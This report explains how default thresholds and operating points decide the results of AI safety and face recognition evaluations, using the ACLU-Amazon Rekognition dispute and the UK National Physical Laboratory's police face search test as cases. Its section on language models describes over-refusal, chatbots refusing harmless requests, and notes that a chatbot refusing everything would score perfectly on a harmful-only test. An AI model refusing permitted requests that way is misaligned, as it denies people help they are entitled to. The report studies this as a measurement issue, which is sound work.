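# How default thresholds and operating points decide what AI safety evaluations conclude

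## What is an operating point, and what does it decide?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers judge the safety of AI systems largely by counting errors. They count how often a face recognition system matches photographs of two different people, a content filter misses a threat, or a chatbot helps with a crime. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage, but that percentage depends on settings somebody chose before the count began. In the narrow sense, an operating point is the pair of error rates a system has at one such setting. For language models, the term covers all the settings used to run and grade the model.

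The threshold is the oldest and best understood of these settings. Most systems that sort cases into yes and no first give each case a numerical score, such as 0.83 for a message that may be harassment or 91 for two photographs that may show the same face. Someone picks a threshold, or cutoff, and the software treats every case that scores at or above it as positive, meaning a match or a violation. The default is the threshold a product uses unless the customer changes it.

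Each decision then ends in one of four ways. A harmful message at or above the cutoff is a hit, and a harmful message below it is a miss. A harmless message at or above the cutoff is a false alarm, and a harmless one below it is a correct rejection. Errors occur because the scores of the two groups overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma. In their example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading of 25 can come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma will miss some cases and wrongly diagnose some healthy patients. Lowering the cutoff catches more cases but also misdiagnoses more healthy patients, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, on which the two groups overlap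 less.

The true positive rate is the share of real positives that a system catches, and the false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags. Swets and his co-authors give illustrative figures for mammography in which changing the threshold changes both rates but not how good the test is. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%.

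### One classifier, two cutoffs

Suppose a platform runs a classifier over 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of cases that really are positive, is 1%. The platform can set a strict or loose cutoff.

| | Strict cutoff | Loose cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 70% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmful messages caught, of 100 | 70 | 95 |
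| Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | about 10 | 495 |
| All messages flagged | about 80 | 590 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 88% | 16% |

At the loose cutoff, the classifier catches 95% of harmful messages, but five out of six of its flags are wrong. A supporter can accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second. Moving to the strict cutoff resolves the critic's complaint, but the critic can then object that the classifier misses 30% of harmful messages.

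Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is little help here. It is 99.6% at the strict cutoff and 95% at the loose one, while a filter that never flags anything scores 99%.

The poor precision at the loose cutoff comes from the base rate. The classifier flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 495, which far outnumber the 95 harmful messages it catches. If a researcher tests the same classifier at the same cutoff on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages, it will flag 4,750 of the former and 250 of the latter. Its precision will then be 95%, even though its true and false positive rates are unchanged. Precision measured on a test set with an artificial mix of cases is therefore a very poor guide to precision in use.

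Swets and colleagues cite estimates for HIV testing among a company's employees, about 3 in 1,000 of whom are infected. By these estimates, an employee who tests positive on a good screening test and again on a confirmatory test still has only a 13% chance of being infected.

### The curve and the area under it

An evaluator can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are near zero at the strictest thresholds, where the system flags almost nothing, and near 100% at the loosest, where it flags almost everything. The curve shows how well the system separates the two groups. The operating point is the point on the curve that corresponds to the threshold someone has chosen.

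Comparing two systems without the curve can lead to the wrong conclusion. If one filter catches 80% with 20% false alarms and another catches 95% with 50%, these two operating points don't show whether the second is better at telling cases apart, worse, or equally good with a different threshold.

Researchers often condense the curve into the area under it (AUC), which is 0.5 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is a sound measure of how well scores rank cases, but an odd description of a system in use, because it averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, all weighted equally. Over half of that range, the system would flag more than half of all harmless cases, and nobody would run a content filter that way. In network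 intrusion detection, according to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), false alarms are such a burden that only false positive rates up to 1 in 10,000 matter, which makes 99.99% of the range irrelevant.

In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using seven ready-made systems that recognise people by face, voice, iris or fingerprint. They compared each system's AUC with its true positive rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, where the system wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 pairs of samples from different people. One voice system had a high AUC of 0.975 but recognised only 45.3% of genuine pairs at that false match rate. A second voice system, with an AUC just 0.024 higher, recognised 94.9%.

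For faces, the two measures ranked the systems in opposite orders. FaceNet had the larger area (0.985 against 0.979 for ArcFace), but ArcFace did better at the strict threshold (92.2% against 91.4%). Ahmed and Imtiaz found the reversal statistically significant, but the margin is under one percentage point, and they acknowledge that they resampled pairs of images rather than people, which can make results look more certain than they are. These limits make the voice result the better example.

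*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) offers a respectable defence of AUC. It proves that the area corresponds to an expected loss if users set their thresholds in particular ways, for example by fixing the share of cases they will flag and drawing that share uniformly at random from 0 to 100%. That assumption might suit a researcher who has no idea where others will use the system, but it doesn't suit a platform where 1% of messages are harmful. Drummond and Holte, in *Cost Curves* (2006), quote the blunt objection that if two systems' curves cross and the user knows which side of the crossing the threshold will fall on, a summary over all possible cost ratios "would be worthless".

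Strict thresholds are hard to evaluate with small samples. The smallest false match rate a test can measure is roughly one divided by its number of negative cases. With 9,900 harmless messages, a rate of 0.1% is based on about ten false alarms, and the sample is too small to support a claim of 0.001%.

### Choosing by cost

Decision theory gives a direct answer to the question of where the cutoff should go. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

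(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it is 0.8. In the standard reference, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan points out that it can be rational to act as if something were true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also notes that ordinary learning methods, which are built to maximise accuracy, implicitly use a cutoff of 0.5. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains that this value is right only when the two errors are equally bad. Using 0.5 by default therefore assumes that they are, whether or not anybody made that judgement deliberately.

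For a whole stream of messages, the average cost per message at a given cutoff is the sum of two terms, which *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) writes out for medical tests:

C_FN × base rate × miss rate + C_FP × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the errors in the example of the 10,000 messages total about 10 + 30 × 9 = 280 with the strict cutoff and 495 + 5 × 9 = 540 with the loose one, so the strict cutoff is better. It remains better until a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people can therefore accept every figure in the table and still recommend opposite settings, because one thinks a missed threat is ten times as bad as a wrongly flagged joke and the other thinks it is fifty times as bad. The base rate can also change which cutoff is better. If 5% of the messages were harmful, the loose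 cutoff would be better once a miss was more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

The same result has a form that signal detection theorists derived in the 1950s, and it shows where on the ROC curve the best point lies. The slope of the curve at any point equals a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier a score at that cutoff is for a harmful message than for a harmless one. The best slope is the ratio of negatives to positives multiplied by the ratio of the costs, C_FP to C_FN. Here that is 99 × 1/9 = 11. A message deserves a flag when its score is at least 11 times as likely to come from a harmful message as from a harmless one. (The full formula also adds the benefits of correct decisions to each side of the cost ratio.)

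According to Swets and colleagues, nobody seems to have done this calculation for HIV tests. Manufacturers set the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began testing people, although alarming a healthy person is a very different mistake from throwing away a pint of clean blood. Nobody adjusted them for the population being tested, either. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 in low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 in visitors to methadone clinics, and that difference alone moves the best slope from about 3,000 to nearly 1. Manufacturers also chose different operating points for similar tests. Two tests with practically the same area under the curve had false positive rates of 17% and 5%, and caught 95% and 92% of infections respectively. Swets and his co-authors knew of no published reason for any of these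 thresholds.

### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if the scores are probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Many classifiers rank cases well but are badly calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple and widely used method whose estimates are too close to 0 or 1 but mostly put cases in the right order. For such a classifier, a cutoff of 0.1 does not correspond to a 10% chance of harm. The remedy is to use cases with known answers, either to recalibrate the scores or to find the best cutoff by trial.

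Calibration also depends on the population. Suppose a developer trains a filter on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, and its scores are well calibrated there. In that set, a message with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful. On a platform where only 1% of messages are harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should leave this message alone, because 8% is below the cutoff of 10%. The right cutoff on the original score would be about 0.92. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, assuming that only the mix has changed and that harmful and harmless messages each look as they did in training. That assumption is doubtful on a real platform, where people adapt their wording to get past the filter.

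Commercial products often report a number that looks like a probability but isn't one. Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, compares two faces and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. In a service card for the product, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the customer decides what counts as a match by setting a threshold on that score. In the developer guide, AWS calls the threshold a "minimum confidence level" and sets it to 80% by default, the setting at issue in Amazon's 2018 dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union. A customer could easily misread "80% confidence" as an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person. That chance can't be calculated from the two images alone, because it also depends on what proportion of the pairs being compared show the same person. On another page, AWS warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match.

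Content filters have the same problem. In earlier documentation for its Moderation service, OpenAI described scores from 0 to 1, with higher values denoting "higher confidence", but told developers not to interpret them as probabilities. A developer copied this documentation into a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. Developers who take the warning seriously must check the scores against labelled messages before applying the cost rule to them.

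### Fixing the false positive rate first

Many organisations set the threshold by deciding what rate of false alarms they will tolerate. A border agency might accept one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people. Its engineers score a large number of such comparisons, put the threshold at the score that only one in 1,000 of them reaches, and accept whatever true positive rate follows. The scores only have to rank cases well, so they don't need to be probabilities, and the agency doesn't have to estimate a base rate or decide how bad a miss would be.

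This is the usual practice in biometrics. The international standard for testing such systems, ISO/IEC 19795-1, calls for error rates at stated operating points, with an uncertainty interval for each. Ahmed and Imtiaz want the miss rate at a fixed false match rate to replace AUC as the headline figure. This seems clearly right for comparing two products, since it holds one error rate constant and shows the other.

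One weakness of running a system at a fixed false positive rate is that it hides the judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A platform that prefers the strict cutoff in the example because "0.1% is our limit" has in effect decided that missing a harmful message is less bad than about 19 false alarms. It might reject that judgement if someone stated it directly. A fixed rate also permits very different numbers of errors. At 0.1%, a service that handles 9,900 harmless messages will wrongly flag about ten of them, and one that handles 50 million will wrongly flag 50,000.

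Sometimes staffing determines the cutoff before anyone discusses costs or rates. A team that can review 100 messages a day can handle the 80 it would receive under the strict cutoff, but not the 590 under the loose one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) treats such capacity limits as the main reason why the algorithm with the larger AUC can be the worse purchase, because part of its advantage may lie at thresholds that the organisation could never use.

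### Operating points for language models

A chatbot has no single score to set a cutoff on, but we can still measure its true and false positive rates if we count a refusal as the positive decision. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the chatbot refuses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which researchers call over-refusal. A safety test with only harmful requests measures only the true positive rate, so a chatbot that refuses everything will get full marks.

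Several settings affect both rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a model's response as a function of the prompt and a configuration. The configuration includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each next word) and the limit on answer length. The tester also decides whether to send each request once or many times, and whether to leave on the guard models, separate classifiers that screen the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The usual headline figure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests for which a grader counts the answer as harmful, measured under one combination of all these choices.

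Changing a classifier's threshold moves its operating point along one fixed curve, but a new system prompt can also change the curve. The prompt may make the chatbot more cautious about everything, which moves it along the same curve, or it may help the chatbot tell a chemistry student from a poisoner, which moves it onto a better one. Either change can raise the refusal rate on harmful requests, and only the over-refusal rate measured under the same settings can distinguish them.

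Whatever judges which answers count as harmful, whether a person, a written rule or another model, also has a threshold, even if nobody wrote it down. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s that shows how much unstated thresholds can differ. Its organisers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to answer yes or no on whether each contained a crack. The technicians' false positive rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Some technicians were better at the job than others, but a spread that wide also means that they had no shared standard for how much evidence justified a yes.

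The effect of the judge on the result is easy to calculate. If a is the true share of harmful answers, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured share is

(judge's true positive rate × a) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − a)).

In one example, two models each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first model and the reverse on the second. An evaluator who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would wrongly report that the second model is safer.

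Suppose the same 10,000 messages are answers from a single chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful, a true rate of 1%. A judge at the strict cutoff flags about 80 answers as harmful, a measured rate of 0.8%, while a judge at the loose cutoff flags 590, or 5.9%. If the evaluation's pass mark is 2%, meaning that a model counts as safe when its measured rate is below 2%, the chatbot passes under the first judge and fails under the second, even though the answers are the same.

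## Why did the ACLU and Amazon report opposite results for one face recognition system?

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, and Amazon both ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition. The ACLU got 28 false matches and Amazon got none. The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%, while Amazon used 99%.

### The ACLU's test

*Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test of Rekognition by the ACLU. The ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into the system and searched them for the face of every sitting senator and representative. For 28 of the 535 members, Rekognition returned a mugshot of someone else. The test cost $12.33, and the ACLU had an independent expert verify it.

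The false positive identification rate (FPIR), which counts only searches for people who aren't in the database, was therefore about 5.2%. But each search compared one face with 25,000 others, and only one in 480,000 of the roughly 13.4 million comparisons was a false match. At the time, the market research firm Forrester was advising buyers to accept a false positive rate of at most one in 50,000, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). At its default setting, Rekognition easily met that standard if Forrester meant comparisons, but missed it by a factor of about 2,600 if Forrester meant searches.

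Snow also reports that nearly 40% of the false matches (11 of the 28) were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. The system therefore falsely matched roughly 10% of members of colour and 4% of white members. If every member had been equally likely to get a false match, a share this high would have happened by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

The cause is less clear, because Snow gives no racial breakdown of the mugshots. If Black people were over-represented among them, Black members of Congress were compared with more similar faces, which could have produced more false matches even if the software was equally accurate for everyone. Amazon suggested that the database might have skewed the results. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* points out that Amazon did not assure readers that its own customers would avoid this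 problem. A police force's mugshot database reflects any skew in its arrests, so Amazon's objection does little to reassure the people police search for.

### Amazon's replies and its own test

An Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty the same day that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. The next day, Wood (2018), who was in charge of deep learning and AI at AWS, told police in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* not to use less than 99%, and to treat a match as only one input among others.

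Wood also reported, according to GeekWire, that Amazon had compared photos of members of Congress with 850,000 faces at a threshold of 99% and found no misidentifications. This database was 34 times the size of the ACLU's. Other things being equal, a larger database makes false matches more likely, because each photo is compared with more faces. The result is therefore decent evidence that false matches of clear portraits are rare at 99%.

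Even if 535 independent searches produce no false matches, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a police force that ran 10,000 searches would get more than 50 false matches.

Amazon reported its threshold, the number of faces and a result of zero false matches, but not how many false matches the same 850,000 faces produced at an 80% threshold. Because the ACLU and Amazon tests used different databases as well as different thresholds, comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the threshold alone.

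The ACLU could have settled that point without a new search, because the similarity scores of the 28 false matches would have shown how many remained at a cutoff of 95% or 99%. Snow doesn't give those scores, and the ACLU did not answer when Route Fifty asked whether it planned to retest at a higher threshold.

A more serious gap is that Amazon didn't report how often Rekognition missed a correct match. A program that never returned a face would also have got zero false matches. To count misses, Amazon would have had to put a second photo of each member into the database and check how often Rekognition found it at the 99% threshold. The ACLU didn't count misses either, but it didn't need to, because its claim was that the product produces false matches. Amazon needed the count because it was recommending a setting to police, who also want to find people.

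Six months later, Amazon responded to an MIT Media Lab study of how well Rekognition classified people's gender from their faces. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that gender classification was a different feature from face matching. He reported that a search of one million images, using photos from parliamentary websites, had produced no false positives at a 99% threshold, but he again gave no miss rate.

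Other evidence suggests that misses were common enough to matter. The analytics company Novetta tested Rekognition against relatively small databases and found that it correctly identified about 90% of subjects. Datanami's *Novetta Analyzes Amazon Rekognition Biometric Performance* reports that Novetta concluded the product was calibrated to reduce false positives, even if that meant relatively many misses. These findings don't establish the miss rate at a 99% threshold, which would also depend on the quality of the photos. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Route Fifty that misses start to increase when the threshold is raised to between 95% and 99%, and that a high threshold makes it easier for someone to defeat the system by slightly changing their appearance.

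### What the sheriff's office did

The ACLU answered that Amazon's advice was hard to find in Rekognition. Customers were not asked what they wanted to use it for, and they all got the same default. Amazon's website also showed an 80% threshold in an example called "Face-Based User Verification", and the ACLU asked why Amazon was displaying that threshold for human faces if it was only good enough for hot dogs and chairs.

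In a second statement, the ACLU (2018) complained that Amazon had moved from a threshold of 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. It also pointed to a 2017 post on Amazon's blog by an analyst at the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. The ACLU said the post set the threshold at 85%.

*Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017) is more awkward for Amazon than the ACLU realised. It describes how the office loaded 300,000 mugshots into Rekognition and built two tools to search them. The web version's code requests up to five faces and sets no threshold, so the default applies. The mobile version's code sets the threshold to 0.85. Rekognition's scale runs from 0 to 100, so the service would probably have read this as less than 1%, which is practically no threshold.

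Adzima also reports a trial in which a detective sent the office 20 photos of people whose identities only he knew. Staff ran each photo through Rekognition and picked the face they thought was the best match, and they were right 75% of the time. Twenty photos is very few, and Adzima doesn't separate the software's misses from the staff's mistakes. Still, the trial measured how often software and staff together found the right person, which neither the ACLU nor Amazon did in 2018.

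The news site Route Fifty (2017) also mistook a similarity score for a success rate when it described the office's app as matching suspects "with no less than 80 percent accuracy".

In early 2019, a reporter asked the sheriff's office, the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed Amazon's advice. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quotes the office's spokesperson as replying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". The spokesperson said the office treated results as leads and did not let investigators take enforcement action on a lead alone.

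A customer who sets no threshold should get the default of 80%, which the ACLU used in its test. But *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a system that returned the five closest faces however low their scores. Business Insider, citing the Washington Post, adds that deputies saw five possible matches per search and no scores. If so, every search for a person who wasn't in the database returned five wrong people, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 100%, compared with 5.2% in the ACLU's test.

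Gizmodo also found a slide from the office that showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but it is an example of the kind of error that Amazon's tests left out.

### What each result supports

The ACLU tested Rekognition at its default settings. The result supports the claim that, at those settings, the system would return mugshots of the wrong people in a noticeable share of searches. Wood wrote that Amazon would expect false positives at the 80% setting. The test is more relevant because the one known police customer, in Washington County, was using a setting at least as loose.

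The ACLU's result is weaker evidence that Rekognition would lead police to the wrong people. Snow described the errors as the software "identifying" members of Congress as people who had been arrested, but at the sheriff's office an investigator would have looked at the candidates before police acted on them. The number of innocent people police would approach depends on how many wrong candidates investigators reject, which the ACLU did not test.

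Amazon's test supports the claim that a careful customer who sets a high threshold can make false matches rare when the photos are good. It doesn't support the claim that police were getting such results, or that Rekognition still finds enough of the right people at a 99% threshold to be worth using.

A 99% threshold is not obviously right for police either. Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Route Fifty that nobody would claim the ACLU's threshold was appropriate for its task. But he also said that police can set a threshold of practically zero when they have time to check the possible matches. He gave the example of the 2018 shooting at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland, where the suspect would not give his name and officials identified him by searching the state's database. Grother would use a high threshold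 when there are too many searches, or too few staff, for people to review the results.

By Grother's reasoning, the sheriff's office's policy was defensible if its investigators really did check. Amazon made the same argument when Gizmodo's report came out. A spokesman praised police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", and the company told Gizmodo that using less than 99% was not an irresponsible use of the product. POGO notes that Amazon soon returned to 99% in policy guidelines, at least for identification and for uses that could threaten civil liberties.

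Amazon's defence of its customer undermines its complaint about the ACLU. If police may reasonably search at a low threshold, then police and the public need to know how many wrong faces the system returns at that threshold. Amazon could fairly say that the ACLU had left out the human review, but it could no longer dismiss 80% as a threshold that police should never use.

In its first reply, the ACLU also argued that changing the threshold "doesn't change the danger" and might make it worse, because governments could use face recognition to track protesters and immigrants. A more accurate system would be better at tracking them. This objection doesn't depend on the 28 false matches, but someone worried only about false matches could accept the technology at a strict enough threshold.

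### What happened afterwards

In June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's killing, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for one year. In May 2021, it extended the moratorium until further notice, according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

The moratorium is still in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026. It covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. The terms set no minimum threshold, but they require any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in such investigations to publicly disclose how it uses face recognition. A trained person must also examine the evidence independently before the agency takes action that could affect someone's civil liberties.

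It is less clear how far the moratorium extends beyond police departments. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Amazon denied relaxing the policy. It said that Rekognition has many features that don't involve comparing faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation.

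Amazon has since published better test results. Its service card for the 2024 version of Rekognition gives both error rates at a threshold of 95%, from a test by the outside laboratory iBeta on high-quality identity photos. In the worst of six demographic groups for each measure, Rekognition recognised 99.97185% of matching pairs and correctly rejected 99.99988% of non-matching ones. The second figure is equivalent to about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. If that rate applied to every comparison in a search of 25,000 faces, about 3% of searches would return a wrong person.

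AWS's current reference page for searching a collection of faces with a photo, *SearchFacesByImage*, still lists a default threshold of 80%. AWS's *FaceSearchSettings* lists the same default for live video, but there the service raises any lower value to 80%. Customers searching with still photos can set the threshold as low as zero.

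## Can a change of threshold make bias in a police face search appear or disappear?

A British test isolates the effect of the threshold, which the ACLU and Amazon tests could not do. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that all UK police forces use to search custody photographs. It reports how often the software returns wrong people and how often it misses the right person, for each demographic group at five thresholds. At the lower thresholds, the software returns wrong people far more often in searches for Black women than for White women. At the highest threshold, it returns no wrong people for either group, but it misses Black people more often than White people. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 because of the false matches, then lowered it a month later.

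### The test

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in police custody. When officers have an image of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone, they search the database with Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID software (version 5.5). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a measurement institute, to test the software. NPL searched with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Its reference database contained about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained another photograph of the volunteer. NPL used these to measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of searches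 that return the right person. It measured the FPIR with 3,914 other searches in which the volunteer was absent from the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A threshold can hardly improve on that, but it can exclude strangers from the results when the right person isn't in the database.

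| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women | Gap (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | about 100 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 | undefined |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | undefined |

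Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the overall FPIR from 32.6% to 2.7% and loses fewer than one in 100 correct matches. Raising it again to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches but loses another seven correct matches in 100.

### A smaller gap and a larger ratio

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates for Black and White women falls from 57 percentage points to 10, which a police force could fairly describe as cutting the bias by more than 80%. Over the same range, the ratio of the two rates rises from about 5 to about 100, so a campaigner could fairly say that the bias had become 20 times worse.

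People who agree to compare groups by ratio can still disagree about bias, because the ratio depends on which outcome they count. At a threshold of 0.70, the software correctly returns nobody in 85.1% of searches for White women and 28.4% of searches for Black women, a ratio of 3. At 0.80, the figures are 99.9% and 90.1%, a ratio of 1.1. Raising the threshold therefore brings the ratio of correct results closer to 1 but makes the ratio of errors worse.

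A simple model explains the pattern. In it, the highest wrong score in each search follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both groups but a higher average for Black women. NPL's rates then imply that the two averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75, and about 1.8 apart at 0.80, where the rate for White women is too small to measure well. The difference is roughly the same at each threshold, as expected, because the threshold doesn't alter the scores. As the threshold rises, the share of each curve above it shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between the two shares. But the share for White women shrinks proportionally faster, so the ratio rises.

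I think the gap matters when choosing a threshold, because it reflects the number of people affected. In 1,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database, 716 return a stranger at a threshold of 0.70 and 99 do at 0.80. White women also get fewer false matches at 0.80, so minimising the ratio would mean choosing 0.70, which is worse for both groups. The ratio is more useful for finding out whether the software has a problem with one group that a better product might fix.

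### Misses at the strictest setting

At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but a different inequality appeared. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. All three differences are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. At 0.80, the three groups' hit rates were within one percentage point of each other.

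The group that does worst also changes. At 0.80, searches for Black women had an FPIR of 9.9%, while the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. At 0.90 the software found 90.1% of Black women but only 83.0% of Black men, the lowest figure for any of the six groups. (The difference between Black men and Black women at 0.90 narrowly fails the usual test of significance.)

A miss rarely harms the person in the photograph, whom police treat as having no custody record. It can harm a victim whose case goes unsolved, or the family of a missing person. Most people will probably think a false match is worse for the individual, but that is a judgement about harm, which error rates don't measure.

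We therefore can't say whether the software is biased without specifying a threshold, a kind of error and a measure of difference. NPL calls a system equitable if it meets any of three conditions: it performs identically for all groups, the differences between groups are not statistically significant, or the differences have no real consequences for the people concerned. The second condition is the weakest, because a small enough test will almost never show a significant difference.

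### What 401 volunteers can show

At a threshold of 0.85, NPL considered the group differences in false matches too small to assess as statistically significant. The overall FPIR of 0.2% is only about eight or nine false matches in 3,914 searches. If every volunteer supplied about the same number of photographs, roughly seven of those came from searches for Black women, who were 15% of the volunteers.

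The seven false matches out of nine could all come from one or two women, because the test included about ten photographs of each volunteer, and a woman who closely resembles someone in the database may be falsely matched in several of hers. The test therefore can't show whether a threshold of 0.85 treats the groups equally. A police force that cited it as showing "no significant bias at 0.85" would be relying on the small number of volunteers.

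The ratio of 100 at 0.80 is fragile for a similar reason. The 0.1% rate for White women corresponds to about one false match in roughly 800 searches. A second false match would have halved the ratio, and with none it would have been infinite. The difference between the two rates is much better established, and is probably between 5 and 15 percentage points given the standard errors NPL reports.

The absolute rates don't apply to police work either. The Police National Database is about 100 times the size of NPL's test database, so false matches are more likely. It also has a different mix of people, which matters because wrong candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the photograph. NPL's database contained about 30,000 images of each group. If the national database follows the arrest figures that NPL cites, it has about six times as many images of Black women as the test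 did, but more than 80 times as many of White women. False matches would then increase for both groups, and more steeply for White women, so the real ratio between their rates at 0.80 is probably well below 100.

### Who ends up on the candidate list

The innocent person at risk in this kind of search is someone in the database rather than the person in the photograph, so NPL also counted the people the software wrongly returned. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no threshold, the top wrong candidate was a Black woman in about 20 of every 100 searches and a White man in about 13. At a threshold of 0.70, the figures were about 13 and about one. The threshold reduced wrong results for both groups, but Black women went from being returned about one and a half times as often as White men to about nine times as often.

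These figures assume that police search for every group equally often. NPL also reweighted the searches to match arrests, 69% of which were of White men. At a threshold of 0.70, White men then made up 29% of the top wrong candidates and were the largest group, even though the software was most accurate for them. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but 27% of the top wrong candidates, and Black women made up 1% of arrests but 9% of those candidates. NPL concludes that whom the police search for can affect the result more than the software's own bias. That is a fair point about totals, but an Asian man with a custody photograph is still much more likely than a White man to come up by mistake.

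### Police raise the threshold, then lower it

According to *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament by Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), NPL shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

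*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK police forces. Police chiefs learned of the findings of bias in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but had turned "a once effective tactic" into one of limited benefit.

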